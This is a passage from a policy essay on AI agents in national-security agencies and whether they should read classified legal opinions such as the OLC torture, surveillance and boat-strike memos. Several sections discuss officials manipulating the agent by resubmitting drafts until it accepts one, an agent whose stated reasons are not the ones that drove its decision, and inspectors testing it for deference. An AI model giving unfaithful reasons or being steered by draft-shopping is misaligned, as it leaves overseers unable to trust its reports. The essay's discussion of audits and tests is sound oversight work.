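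Goitein borrows several of these ideas and adds a panel drawn from several agencies. An agency that wanted to keep a legal interpretation secret would have to persuade the panel that disclosure was highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or major economic damage. She models it on an existing panel that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document, and that has historically granted 75 per cent of them. The likely reason, which she takes from the transparency advocate Steven Aftergood, is that each agency wants to protect genuine secrets but has no stake in hiding another agency's embarrassments. Secrecy would last four years, and the panel could renew it twice, each time by unanimous vote, so no interpretation could stay secret for more than twelve years.

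Goitein would also bar secrecy for passages of pure legal analysis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a former head of the office that oversees classification told a Senate hearing on secret law that the secrecy of OLC's torture memorandum was "one of the worst abuses" of the system he had seen. If Goitein is right that legal analysis is harmless by itself, the agency could black out the names of informants and then let an AI agent read the analysis.

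These reforms would make most of the agent's steps easier. A public index would reveal some of the opinions that officials had failed to mention, and an expiry date would force a current official to take responsibility for an old opinion. Rudesill's corps could audit the agent's findings. The agent could not replace the corps, because it would work for the executive branch, while the corps would include members who answer to Congress and the courts.

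Full publication would go further. Rudesill supports a bill, the DOJ OLC Transparency Act, that would require OLC to publish its future opinions promptly and create a process for publishing old ones. If Congress passed it and the executive complied, an agent could look up OLC's reasoning as it looks up a statute. Writing shortly before President Trump's second term, Rudesill saw little hope of this. The access view is therefore a second-best proposal for a government that still keeps its legal opinions secret.

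### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025), part of which appears as the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, that putting an AI inside this system could also make it worse. Her title refers to opaque AI systems used by agencies whose own work is hard to see.

Lawyers in national security agencies do much of the work that courts do elsewhere, and Deeks thinks AI will make their job harder. A lawyer can ask a human official why he chose a target, but may be unable to find out which factors determined an algorithm's choice. She may not know what data a contractor trained it on, or whether the government had any right to that data. Some statutes and treaties were written on the assumption that a human would make a particular judgment, so it is unclear whether a machine may make it. Officials have misdescribed even ordinary software.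 The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and gave the FISC a false account of them.

Deeks also expects power to move from lawyers to engineers, who build values into a system when they decide what it should prioritise. An agent that reads legal opinions would shift more power to engineers than a targeting system does, because they would decide how much weight the agent gives a statute relative to a government lawyer's interpretation of it. They might make that choice without noticing, by rewarding the model in training for being helpful to officials.

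The argument about reasons is harder to apply. Deeks says it is difficult to make the executive justify its choices when its systems do not reveal how they reached a result. An agent that writes a legal finding gives more justification than a program that only produces a score, and more than many officials, who may write nothing down. But the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. An inspector general could test this by giving the agent the same order again with one fact changed, or with the opinion's main argument removed. If the agent had called that argument decisive but gives the same answer without it, the record is unreliable.

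She adds that leaks and quarrels between agencies have often checked secret programmes, and that AI may weaken both. The access design does little to repair this loss. A human analyst who read a dreadful opinion could resign, complain to colleagues or call a reporter. The agent can only refuse and file a report, so a great deal depends on who reads the report and whether they act.

### Closed compartments and missing opinions

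Officials sometimes hide an opinion from colleagues in their own administration. The White House confined the torture memos to a handful of lawyers and ordered OLC not to show them to the State Department, which would have objected strongly. John Yoo wrote OLC's opinions on warrantless surveillance without his supervisors knowing about the programme. Goitein uses both cases as examples of what happens when nobody can correct a mistake. An administration that keeps an opinion from its own diplomats is unlikely to trust a model built by a private company with it.

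The agency can partly answer this objection by running a copy of the model inside the restricted programme, where the company need not see anything. The model would read the opinion there, and the agency would erase its memory when the task is done. The firmer answer is that the agent gives no weight to an opinion it may not read. Officials can still keep the opinion hidden, but they then lose the agent's help with any order that public law would forbid, and have to find people to do the work.

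The company would still be unable to see how its model behaves in classified settings. If the model misreads a certain kind of classified opinion, its makers may never learn about it. Government staff would have to find the fault, and they may lack the expertise. Deeks quotes a national commission on AI whose staff interviewed many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts".

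Access can also mislead the agent if officials choose which opinions it sees. They could give it a 2002 torture memo without disclosing that the memo was later withdrawn. Fetching opinions from a register helps if the register is complete, but OLC's public lists give little reason to think it would be. When POGO asked for the opinions issued between January 2014 and March 2017, OLC sent a list that left out classified opinions and blacked out 11 of the 24 unclassified titles. The visible titles did not include a January 2017 memo approving President Trump's first travel ban, although The New York Times had already obtained it. Outsiders cannot tell whether OLC keeps better records internally.

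The agent could therefore ask the official to state in writing that he knows of no contrary or later opinion. If he lied, an inspector general would have something to investigate. But no register would include advice that OLC never wrote down. An official who hears over the telephone that his plan is probably illegal can choose not to ask for a memo, leaving no unfavourable opinion for the agent to find.

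### Opinions written to order

Officials already have reasons to want favourable legal opinions. CIA officers called part of one memo on torture a "Golden Shield" against prosecution. If an AI agent would act only on a written opinion, officials would know what they had to get and would have another reason to seek it. Harold Koh, who once worked at OLC, has written that the office is eager to please its clients.

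Senator Charles Grassley warned in 2012, in remarks that POGO quotes, that people writing a secret memo nobody can review have an incentive to make outlandish claims of presidential power. OLC can later publish an opinion on the same subject and cite the secret memo to support the opinion's weak arguments. Readers cannot see that the memo's arguments were weak too. Grassley said the number of administrations supporting the expanded power then goes "from zero to two", while neither takes responsibility for the expansion.

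An opinion written to order may also contain hardly any argument. OLC approved the 2017 travel ban "with respect to form and legality" in a two-page memo, and courts soon put the ban on hold. The Justice Department told reporters that OLC's reviews of executive orders are usually very cursory. An agent that checked only whether the OLC document was genuine would have accepted the memo.

The design has some protection against this, because the agent judges an opinion by its reasoning rather than by who signed it. If the agent gives no weight to memos it cannot read, a secret opinion that cites another secret opinion gains nothing from the citation, and its author has to look for support in public law. Goitein's panel and expiry dates would add human readers who have less reason to please the president.

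These protections are weaker against an agency that controls the agent. The agency's lawyers could show the agent one draft after another and keep the version it accepts, which a lawyer cannot do with a judge. After fifty attempts, the winning draft might contain a better argument, or only phrases that happen to sway the model. The agency could log every draft it shows to the agent, and the inspector general could keep a separate copy of the model that the drafters cannot use. But a president who can pick his lawyers may also be able to pick his inspectors general. Supporters of access have no good answer to that problem unless people outside the executive branch can read both the opinion and the log.

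### Reading the opinion and then deferring to it

An agent that has read an opinion may accept it just because it looks official. OLC's memos are long, confidently worded and full of citations, and a model trained on legal writing may have learned that such documents are usually right. The agent would then make the same decisions as if it had deferred to the opinion without reading it.

The agent can reasonably be persuaded by an opinion, since OLC's lawyers often know more about the programme than it does. But its agreement is useful only if it would have disagreed with a worse opinion. If the agent writes down its own reading of the statute before it sees the opinion, the agency can spot a sudden change of mind. The agency could also have a second copy of the model argue against the opinion, much as outside lawyers sometimes argue before the FISC, although both copies would probably have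 the same blind spots.

Experiments can show how readily models defer to authority, and inspectors could run their own. They could give an agent an OLC opinion that relies on an overruled case, or a sound argument without OLC's letterhead. An agent that approved the first and rejected the second would be responding to authority. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to disclose any tests of how reliably their agents obey the law. For government agents, those tests should include flawed official opinions.

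### The phone records with the ruling attached

In the phone-records case, the agent would ask for the ruling's docket number and for someone with the authority to open the file before starting work. If nobody would open it, the agent would judge the order by public law and probably refuse.

Suppose the agency opens the file, and the ruling is genuine and still in force. The agent compares the order with the ruling's terms. If the court allowed searches only for people linked to terrorism, and one suspect is a drug dealer with no such link, the agent leaves him out. A deferential agent with only an official's written assurance would probably have searched for him too. Giving the agent access to the ruling therefore limits what officials can do, even when the agent accepts the court's view of the law.

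The agent then reaches that view. As Goitein describes it, the court held that the government could collect irrelevant records as long as relevant ones were buried among them. No public case goes that far, which is one of the agent's warning signs. A well-argued ruling might still lower the agent's estimate of the chance that an appeals court would find the programme unlawful from 60 per cent to 45 per cent. The agent would then process the records if its designers thought wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal equally bad, but would still refuse if they thought wrongful obedience four times worse. If the file contained only an order, with no explanation of how the records were relevant, the estimate would stay near 60 per cent and the agent would refuse in both cases.

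Whatever the agent decided, it would report its finding to the inspector general and the intelligence committees. Those committees were already entitled to the court's significant opinions, yet the programme remained secret until the leaks of 2013. Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate in 2011 that it was "almost as if there were two Patriot Acts", but he did not reveal what the hidden one allowed. Committee members could not have discussed the agent's report in public. The agent's refusal would have been a stronger check than its report, because officials would have had to find people to search the records of millions by other means.

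## What disclosure showed about classified executive branch opinions

An agent's trust in a hidden opinion should depend partly on how good hidden opinions usually are. Several have come out, in full or in part, and outsiders can compare them with the public law an agent would have had at the time. The fullest record concerns the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC) 2002 memos on interrogating terrorist suspects.

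### The interrogation memos

A 1994 statute makes torture outside the United States a federal crime. It defines torture as an act by someone with official authority who specifically intends to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. Congress did not define severe physical pain. Mental pain counts only if it amounts to "prolonged mental harm" from one of four causes, such as a threat of imminent death.

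On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, signed a 50-page opinion on the statute for the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, had drafted most of it. They concluded that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, such as "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental harm had to last for months or even years.

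Because the torture statute leaves "severe" undefined, Yoo and Bybee based their argument about physical pain on the use of "severe pain" in unrelated federal statutes on health benefits. Those statutes describe a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms so acute, including severe pain, that a sensible person would expect serious danger to health, or serious damage to an organ or bodily function, without prompt medical care. They inferred that pain is severe when it reaches the level that accompanies such damage.

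But the health statutes treat severe pain as a warning sign and do not specify how bad pain must be to count as severe. A patient with a kidney stone can be in agony while every organ works. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran OLC, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that the health law had nothing to do with torture and did not define "severe pain". The borrowed definition also shifted attention from how much a prisoner suffered to how badly he was injured, which suited interrogators who planned to cause pain without leaving injuries.

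The rest of the opinion protected even interrogators whose conduct met this definition. It said that an interrogator violated the statute only if causing severe pain was his precise objective, and that knowing he would cause it was not enough. Bybee and Yoo also argued that Congress could not constitutionally apply the statute to interrogations the president ordered as commander-in-chief. They did not discuss Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the leading case on presidents who act against a statute, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

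Bybee signed a second opinion the same day, for the CIA's acting general counsel. It approved ten techniques for use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, from a slap in the face to waterboarding. In waterboarding, interrogators strap a man to a board and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning. Bybee accepted that waterboarding was a threat of imminent death, but approved it because the CIA had told OLC that American servicemen who underwent it in training suffered no lasting mental harm. The CIA had also described Zubaydah as a senior al-Qaeda figure who was hiding knowledge of future attacks, and had said it would not repeat the techniques much. Bybee warned that his advice might not apply if the facts changed.

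Even if Bybee had been right about the law, his opinion would not have covered what the CIA did, because some of the facts it assumed later changed and others had been wrong from the start. Interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. The CIA's inspector general reported in 2004 that they had used much more water than was used in military survival training. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2014 that the CIA had later concluded Zubaydah was not a member of al-Qaeda.

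The White House had kept the memos from most of the government's lawyers, but early in 2003 a Pentagon working group took up the memos' reasoning, and the top lawyers of the military services objected in writing. One of them, Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force, warned that some of the more extreme techniques would on their face violate domestic criminal law. He and his colleagues disagreed with OLC after reading the same public statutes, without any special information about al-Qaeda.

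The Washington Post published a leaked copy of the opinion on the definition of torture in June 2004, after news organisations had published photographs in April of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Goldsmith withdrew the opinion that month but left the one on the ten techniques in force. In December OLC published a replacement by his successor, Daniel Levin, who rejected the organ-failure standard and dropped the argument about the commander-in-chief. But Levin wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on detainees and did not think his new standard would change any of their conclusions.

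In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, the next head of the office, signed three more classified opinions. He again approved waterboarding and approved using the techniques in combination, over the objections of the deputy attorney general, James Comey. One of the three concluded that the techniques would not even violate the treaty ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. That December Congress wrote the same ban into American law. Most members did not know that OLC had already found the CIA's techniques compatible with it. The New York Times revealed the 2005 opinions in 2007. Until then, anyone who relied on the published 2004 opinion would have thought that the government had corrected its mistake.

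President Obama ordered officials in January 2009 to stop relying on these opinions. In April the Justice Department released the techniques memo and the three memos from 2005, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued to obtain. The department also promised not to prosecute officers who had relied on the advice in good faith. After investigating for nearly five years, its internal ethics office found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duties.

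David Margolis, a senior career official in the department, overruled both findings in January 2010. He thought the two men had shown poor judgment, but that the ethics office had not held them to a clear and established standard. He was also not convinced that Yoo had knowingly given advice he believed to be wrong. Margolis did not defend the memos' legal reasoning, and he feared that Yoo's sincere but extreme views on presidential power had clouded his view of his duty to his client. Because of Margolis's decision, the department did not refer either man to the state authorities that discipline lawyers.

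The memos had serious defenders. Michael Mukasey, President Bush's last attorney general, objected that the ethics office was second-guessing lawyers who had worked under great pressure after the September 2001 attacks. Some legal authority also supported setting a high bar for torture. In Ireland v. United Kingdom (1978), which Bybee cited, the European Court of Human Rights held that five British techniques, including sleep deprivation and forced standing against a wall, were inhuman and degrading but not torture.

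An agent that knew only the public law would therefore have had to judge each technique separately. It would have refused to help with waterboarding, which an ordinary person would recognise as torture without reading any cases. In United States v. Lee (1984), which OLC never mentioned, a federal appeals court upheld a Texas deputy's conviction over what the judges called "water torture" of prisoners. The agent might have judged sleep deprivation or confinement in a box about equally likely to be legal or illegal, and it could hardly have called one slap torture. It would have lacked the CIA's data from military training, but those data came from volunteers who knew that their instructors would stop.

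### Warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2004

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a warrant when it suspected a link to terrorism. The agency also began collecting telephone and internet records in bulk. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court order for most such interception inside the country. Congress had specified that this act and the criminal wiretap laws were the "exclusive means" of conducting it. The act also covered wartime, allowing surveillance without an order for fifteen days after a declaration of war.

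Yoo wrote the first opinion directly on the programme a month after it began. He argued that Congress had not clearly stated an intention to limit the president's power over national security searches, so officials should read the act as leaving that power intact. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "exclusive means". The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that Yoo had not dealt with the fifteen-day provision and had again left out Youngstown.

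Hardly anyone could tell him so, because he was the only OLC lawyer the White House had told about the programme. After he left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and then Goldsmith took over the project and found that his opinions did not even accurately describe everything the agency was doing.

In March 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders came close to resigning over the programme, Bush first renewed it without their certification and then agreed to halt the bulk collection of internet records, among other changes. On 6 May Goldsmith signed a new 108-page opinion that defended the rest of the programme on a different ground. In September 2001 Congress had authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. Goldsmith argued that this included intercepting the enemy's messages, as armies have always done. The surveillance act punished only surveillance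 that no statute authorised, and he reasoned that the 2001 resolution was a statute authorising the programme.

This is a much better argument, and the executive was willing to make it in public. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and a month later the Justice Department published a white paper that relied on the same resolution. The department could point to Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004), in which the Supreme Court had read the resolution to permit the detention of a citizen captured while fighting for the enemy. Opponents answered that Congress had specifically addressed wartime surveillance in a 1978 law, and that a general resolution on force should not be read as implicitly repealing that law.

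No appeals court decided whether the programme was lawful. A trial judge in Detroit held it unlawful in 2006, but the appeals court found in 2007 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Another trial judge ruled against the government in 2010, and an appeals court reversed him on the ground of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that bars many suits against the government. By then the surveillance court had begun authorising much of the collection. The department released the opinions by Yoo and Goldsmith with heavy redactions in 2011 and published fuller versions in 2014.

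An agent judging by public law in 2001 would have refused to intercept Americans' calls without a court order. It would have been more confident than in the phone-records case, because the statute addressed the question directly. The 2001 resolution was public, so the agent could have thought of the argument from it independently, but it would have found no decision that read a law on military force that way. After Hamdi, its confidence should have fallen somewhat. It would not have known the operational details, but none of them could have justified Yoo's reading of "exclusive means."

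### Killing Anwar al-Awlaki

The July 2010 opinion on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, is the most defensible of the older opinions. In it, David Barron, the acting head of OLC, concluded that the government could kill al-Awlaki even though a federal statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad, the Constitution forbids the government to take a life without due process, and a published executive order bans assassination.

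Barron began with the definition of murder, which covers only "unlawful" killing. American law has long treated some killings by officials as lawful, such as a soldier's killing of an enemy in battle, and Barron thought the statute on murdering Americans abroad kept that exception. He argued that a strike on al-Awlaki would fall within it because Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda. For the facts, he relied on officials, who had told him that al-Awlaki was helping to lead operations against the United States, that he posed a continuing threat, and that capturing him was not feasible.

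Earlier that year, OLC had written a shorter opinion that concentrated on other questions. According to The New York Times, Barron and his colleague Martin Lederman looked harder at the murder statute after a law professor raised it on a blog. The professor had no access to their opinion or to the intelligence, but he improved a secret opinion by reading public law and guessing correctly what the government might be planning.

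A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and officials then defended the legality of such strikes in speeches. Early in 2013 NBC News obtained a Justice Department "white paper" that summarised the reasoning. These disclosures eventually led the federal appeals court in New York to order the release of parts of the opinion in April 2014. Time reported the court's conclusion that the department had waived its right to secrecy after releasing the white paper. In an article that Truthout carried, the Brennan Center welcomed the ruling as a sign that the government cannot "cherry-pick" what it reveals about the law. Some senators had demanded to see the opinion before they voted on Barron's nomination to an appeals court. In June the New York court published it as an attachment to its revised ruling, with much of the factual evidence blacked out.

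Civil liberties groups still disputed it. Yemen was far from the fighting in Afghanistan, and nobody had argued al-Awlaki's side before officials decided they could kill him. His father had tried to do that in court in 2010, but a judge dismissed the case, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the question belonged to the political branches.

A public-law agent would have refused if told only to help kill an American in Yemen. But it could have worked out Barron's exception from published law, then asked a named official to confirm the facts that the exception requires. It would have lacked mainly the evidence, rather than the legal argument. FBI interview summaries made public in 2017 support some of that evidence. They record that the man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 told interviewers that al-Awlaki had guided him.

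### The strikes on suspected drug boats

In 2025 the government again began killing people on the basis of a classified opinion, this time people it suspected of smuggling drugs. *Opinion & Order*, by the federal judge Engelmayer (2026), sets out the sequence. On 25 July President Trump authorised military force against criminal groups the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anybody on board. The first strikes came on 2 September, and OLC issued its opinion on 5 September. By the end of September 2026 the military had conducted 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

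Lawyers may have developed the opinion before it was signed. According to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes*, an official told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that it came from a working group of lawyers from the White House and several agencies. Even so, if someone had told an agent on 2 September that OLC had cleared the strikes, there would have been no final opinion to request.

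Outsiders know the opinion's reasoning only secondhand. The administration maintains that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Officials who know the opinion told The Intercept (2025) that it rests on a theory about the sale of the drugs, not on Trump's claim that each boat would otherwise kill 25,000 Americans. A later OLC opinion gives some indication of this theory. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* cites a passage stating that the law of armed conflict permits killing civilians who take part in hostilities "by assisting in war-sustaining activities".

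In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. If drug sales pay for a cartel's violence, and paying for violence counts as taking part in it, then a man who carries cocaine becomes a target. Just Security rejects the premise that paying for violence counts as taking part in it. Under that premise, a farmer who sold coca leaves to the cartel might be a target too.

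Members of Congress and their staff could read the opinion in mid-November 2025. One senator said afterwards that it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The same page cites press reports that OLC also tried to shield those who took part from later prosecution. An officer normally has to obey an order unless it is patently illegal, like the Navy handbook's example of an order to murder a civilian. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* argues that OLC's approval removes the officer's dilemma about whether to obey by giving him immunity. An AI agent has no use for immunity, so OLC's approval doesn't remove the dilemma for the agent.

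A public-law agent would have refused these orders. Smuggling is a crime, and the Coast Guard had long stopped smugglers' boats and arrested their crews. MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes* reports the White House's statement that intelligence agencies had linked every vessel to a designated terrorist group that was trafficking drugs at the time. The agent would not have had that intelligence, but having it would not have changed its answer, because a gang's boat full of cocaine is still a police matter unless there is a war. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told MS NOW that some of the groups are not capable of being in an armed conflict with the United States. The legal case for the orders therefore depends on a secret interpretation of the law as well as secret facts.

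It is less clear whether the strikes are also manifestly unlawful, since an ordinary person may well believe a president who declares that the country is at war with the cartels. The second strike on a boat on 2 September is a much clearer case. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* describes how it killed two men who were clinging to the wreckage. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Even an agent with the narrowest duty to refuse should have refused that order, whether or not the country was at war.

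### The fight over the boat-strike opinion

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the opinion in December 2025. The government argued that OLC only gives advice, the same argument that had kept an FBI opinion secret in 2014. In a July 2026 letter, the U.S. government (2026) told the court that legal advice is "only one of many inputs" into a decision on military action. In public, however, officials had repeatedly cited the opinion as the reason the strikes were lawful. A letter from the ACLU (2026) pointed to the acting attorney general's testimony at his confirmation hearing that month as a further example.

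On 30 September Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had adopted the opinion as its "working law", so the privileges for deliberation and legal advice no longer protected it. In the 2014 case, by contrast, the FBI had never adopted OLC's view. Officials can apparently lose these privileges by publicly citing their legal advice too often.

That left the privilege for communications with the president, which is harder to overcome. Engelmayer held that the government could lose it by circulating the opinion beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than informing the president's decisions. He ordered the government to tell him, in private if it wished, who had read the opinion and why. The government asked him to reconsider, arguing that circulation inside the executive branch could never waive the privilege and that answering would violate the separation of powers. He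 called each argument "baseless" on 27 October. More filings followed in November. In early December, CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported that he was still weighing the question. Even if the government loses the privilege, the opinion remains classified, and he has yet to decide whether classification alone justifies withholding it.

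This ruling gives the government a reason to keep such an opinion from the people who act on it. Judge Engelmayer asked whether officials had circulated the opinion to communicate "operational concepts" to military personnel, which would have weakened their claim to secrecy. Showing it to an AI agent that plans strikes might weaken that claim in the same way, which would be a new obstacle to the access view.

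The Justice Department is already using the privilege for other subjects. In November 2026 it relied on the privilege to withhold the legal analysis that let Trump accept a jumbo jet from Qatar, CBS News reported. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads OLC and reportedly signed the still-secret boat-strike opinion, is now a nominee for a federal judgeship. Senators used Barron's nomination to press for the release of his opinion. A watchdog group filed a bar complaint against Gaiser on 18 November, Truthout reports.

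### Seizing Nicolás Maduro

The government treated its opinion on Venezuela differently. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to the United States to face charges. Ten days later, the Justice Department published a redacted version of its legal opinion, while Congress received a classified one. WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that the opinion is 22 pages long and dated 23 December, so unlike the boat-strike opinion, it preceded the operation.

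The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The United Nations Charter, a treaty the United States has ratified, generally forbids using force on another country's territory. OLC addressed Congress's power by predicting that the operation would be too limited in scale, scope and duration to count as war under the Constitution. It could draw on its own published precedents for this test, including its opinion on the Libyan air campaign.

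On the Charter, it relied on an opinion that Bybee's predecessor William Barr wrote in 1989 as head of the office. Barr argued that the president could order arrests abroad even if they violated international law. His opinion had also been secret. He gave Congress a summary of his conclusions but withheld the text, which the public did not see in full until the 1990s. In 2025 OLC accepted the point without arguing for it.

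Pompilio (2026) concluded in Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* that OLC had found the operation consistent with international law. Bertrand and Cohen report in *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn’t constrained by US or international law* that OLC reached no definitive conclusion on that question because it thought international law does not restrict the president "as a matter of domestic law". The passages Bertrand and Cohen quote fit their account better than Pompilio's. An official who told an AI agent that OLC had found the operation lawful under the UN Charter would have overstated the opinion.

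The opinion's most unusual feature is how OLC handled the facts. Officials briefed the office on the plan on 22 December, and it signed the opinion the next day. It wrote that, based on the briefing, "the president could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the operation. The office relied on the officials' word that the operation would stay small and did not certify this itself. Its conclusion covered only the operation they described, which had to use force in proportion to the arrest. The office also noted that commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces, so it had not found grounds for an attack on Venezuela itself.

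All legal advice given before an operation depends on a forecast. But Just Security observes that OLC went further than usual by setting out the arguments and leaving the president to decide whether the operation was constitutional. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* points out that the office answers only the questions the White House asks, using the facts the White House supplies. An agent told that OLC had approved the operation would have had permission only for one plan, as its promoters described it, on one day. That permission would not have covered troops who stayed for a month.

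A public-law agent would have judged the operation a probable breach of the Charter but would have struggled to decide whether it was lawful under domestic law. Courts have avoided deciding when a military operation becomes a war. They have also tried defendants whom the government abducted abroad, which the Supreme Court allowed in United States v. Alvarez-Machain (1992), but that ruling concerns the trial, not the legality of the raid. The agent could have applied OLC's published test of scale, scope and duration only if someone had shown it the plan. It might have put the odds that the operation was lawful under domestic law close to even.

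Readers cannot fully check the released Venezuela opinion because it relies on OLC's earlier advice on the cartels, at least some of which is still secret. In the opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), OLC writes of that advice, "We adopt rather than repeat their analysis here".

### How far the record can be trusted

These opinions became public by different routes, and the route affects which opinions outsiders get to judge.

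| Opinion | First substantial text in public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of torture, August 2002 | June 2004 | 22 months | Leak |
| Ten interrogation techniques, August 2002 | April 2009 | 6 years 8 months | New president, during a lawsuit |
| Warrantless surveillance, November 2001 | 2011, heavily redacted | More than 9 years | Lawsuits, after a leak about the programme |
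| Killing of al-Awlaki, July 2010 | June 2014 | Nearly 4 years | Appeals court, in a lawsuit |
| Boat strikes, September 2025 | None by early December 2026 | Nearly 15 months so far | Lawsuit continues |
| Seizure of Maduro, December 2025 | January 2026, redacted | 3 weeks | Government's choice |

Leaks and lawsuits are more likely to expose bad opinions than sound ones. An official who thinks a classified memo is sound and routine has no reason to risk prison by giving it to a reporter, and campaign groups spend their money on programmes that shock people. Suppose OLC wrote 200 classified opinions and 20 were badly wrong. If half of the bad ones and one in twenty of the sound ones came out, the public would see ten bad opinions and nine sound ones. It would conclude that the office is wrong more than half the time, when its true error rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but a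 total of 200 is plausible, since researchers have counted at least 135 classified opinions for 1998 to 2013 alone.

Governments tend to release the opinions they are willing to defend. The administration published its reasons for seizing Maduro within days but has fought for a year to withhold its reasons for the boat strikes. It might think the second opinion is weaker, or it might be withholding it because the strikes are still going on. Opinions that a plan is illegal are the hardest to observe. When an agency drops a plan on OLC's advice, there is no scandal to investigate and probably no document to sue for, so the record understates how often the office restrains the government.

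Secrecy is also not the only cause of bad legal reasoning. Truthout reports that OLC has openly declared unconstitutional the Presidential Records Act, which governs what presidents must preserve. An office can write opinions to please the president even when it publishes them. But publication at least lets opponents respond at once, whereas the CIA was able to use its techniques memo for years before outsiders could test its reasoning.

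Internal review sometimes worked. Goldsmith, who held the security clearances that outside critics lacked, withdrew the opinion defining torture and rejected parts of the surveillance programme. But both corrections came slowly. He replaced Yoo's surveillance opinion two and a half years after it was written, and he withdrew the torture opinion in the same month that it appeared in a newspaper. Each correction also began when someone arrived who had not written the original opinion.

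The bias in the record matters less for an AI agent than for someone grading OLC as a whole. Officials seldom need a secret opinion for plainly lawful work, so the agent will mostly hear of such opinions after it has objected to an order, and opinions of that kind are the ones people leak and sue over. An agent that has just refused to waterboard a prisoner would therefore learn a good deal from the torture memos, even though they are poor evidence of how good the office's average opinion is.

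## What disclosure showed about secret surveillance court rulings

President Bush halted the bulk collection of internet records in March 2004, but it resumed that July with the approval of Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, then the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). In a secret opinion, she accepted that data about the emails of a vast number of people was "relevant" to terrorism investigations because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few messages that mattered.

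An AI agent has better reason to trust an approval from a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) than an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). OLC advises the government as its client, whereas the government is only a party before the FISC, and the court's judges keep their posts in the ordinary courts however they rule. But the judges usually hear only from the government, and Donohue warns that one-sided, closed hearings make poor decisions more likely. Since 2013, outsiders have been able to read many of the court's rulings and see how far the judges' independence made up for hearing only one side.

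### What the court made of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the court for an order to hand over business records. After Congress amended the section in March 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is the checking agents do before they open an investigation. The order could cover only the kinds of things that a grand jury or a court could demand.

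On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA), every day, the records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records did not include what anyone said. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to a terrorist group, and could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps. If each phone had been in contact with 75 others, a search from one suspect's number would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

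Howard did not explain in his order how all these records could be relevant. The government had given him a memorandum arguing that the records included terrorists' calls, and nobody had answered it. Other judges renewed the order about every 90 days.

Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme because he sat on the intelligence committee. In May 2011, as Congress prepared to extend section 215, he told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say which word he meant, and Congress extended the section for four years. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, attributes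 the answer to the government's habit of using "collecting" to mean searching the data. But Clapper later called the answer clearly erroneous and said he had not been thinking of section 215.

In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. On 29 August Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full justification of the phone programme, which it had first approved more than seven years earlier. She reasoned that relevance is a low standard, and that the records were relevant as a whole because investigators could not know in advance which calls belonged to unknown terrorists. She also argued that Congress had adopted this reading by extending section 215 after the executive offered members a classified briefing paper. Ordinary members of the House apparently never received the 2011 version of that paper. Eagan noted that no phone company had ever challenged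 an order.

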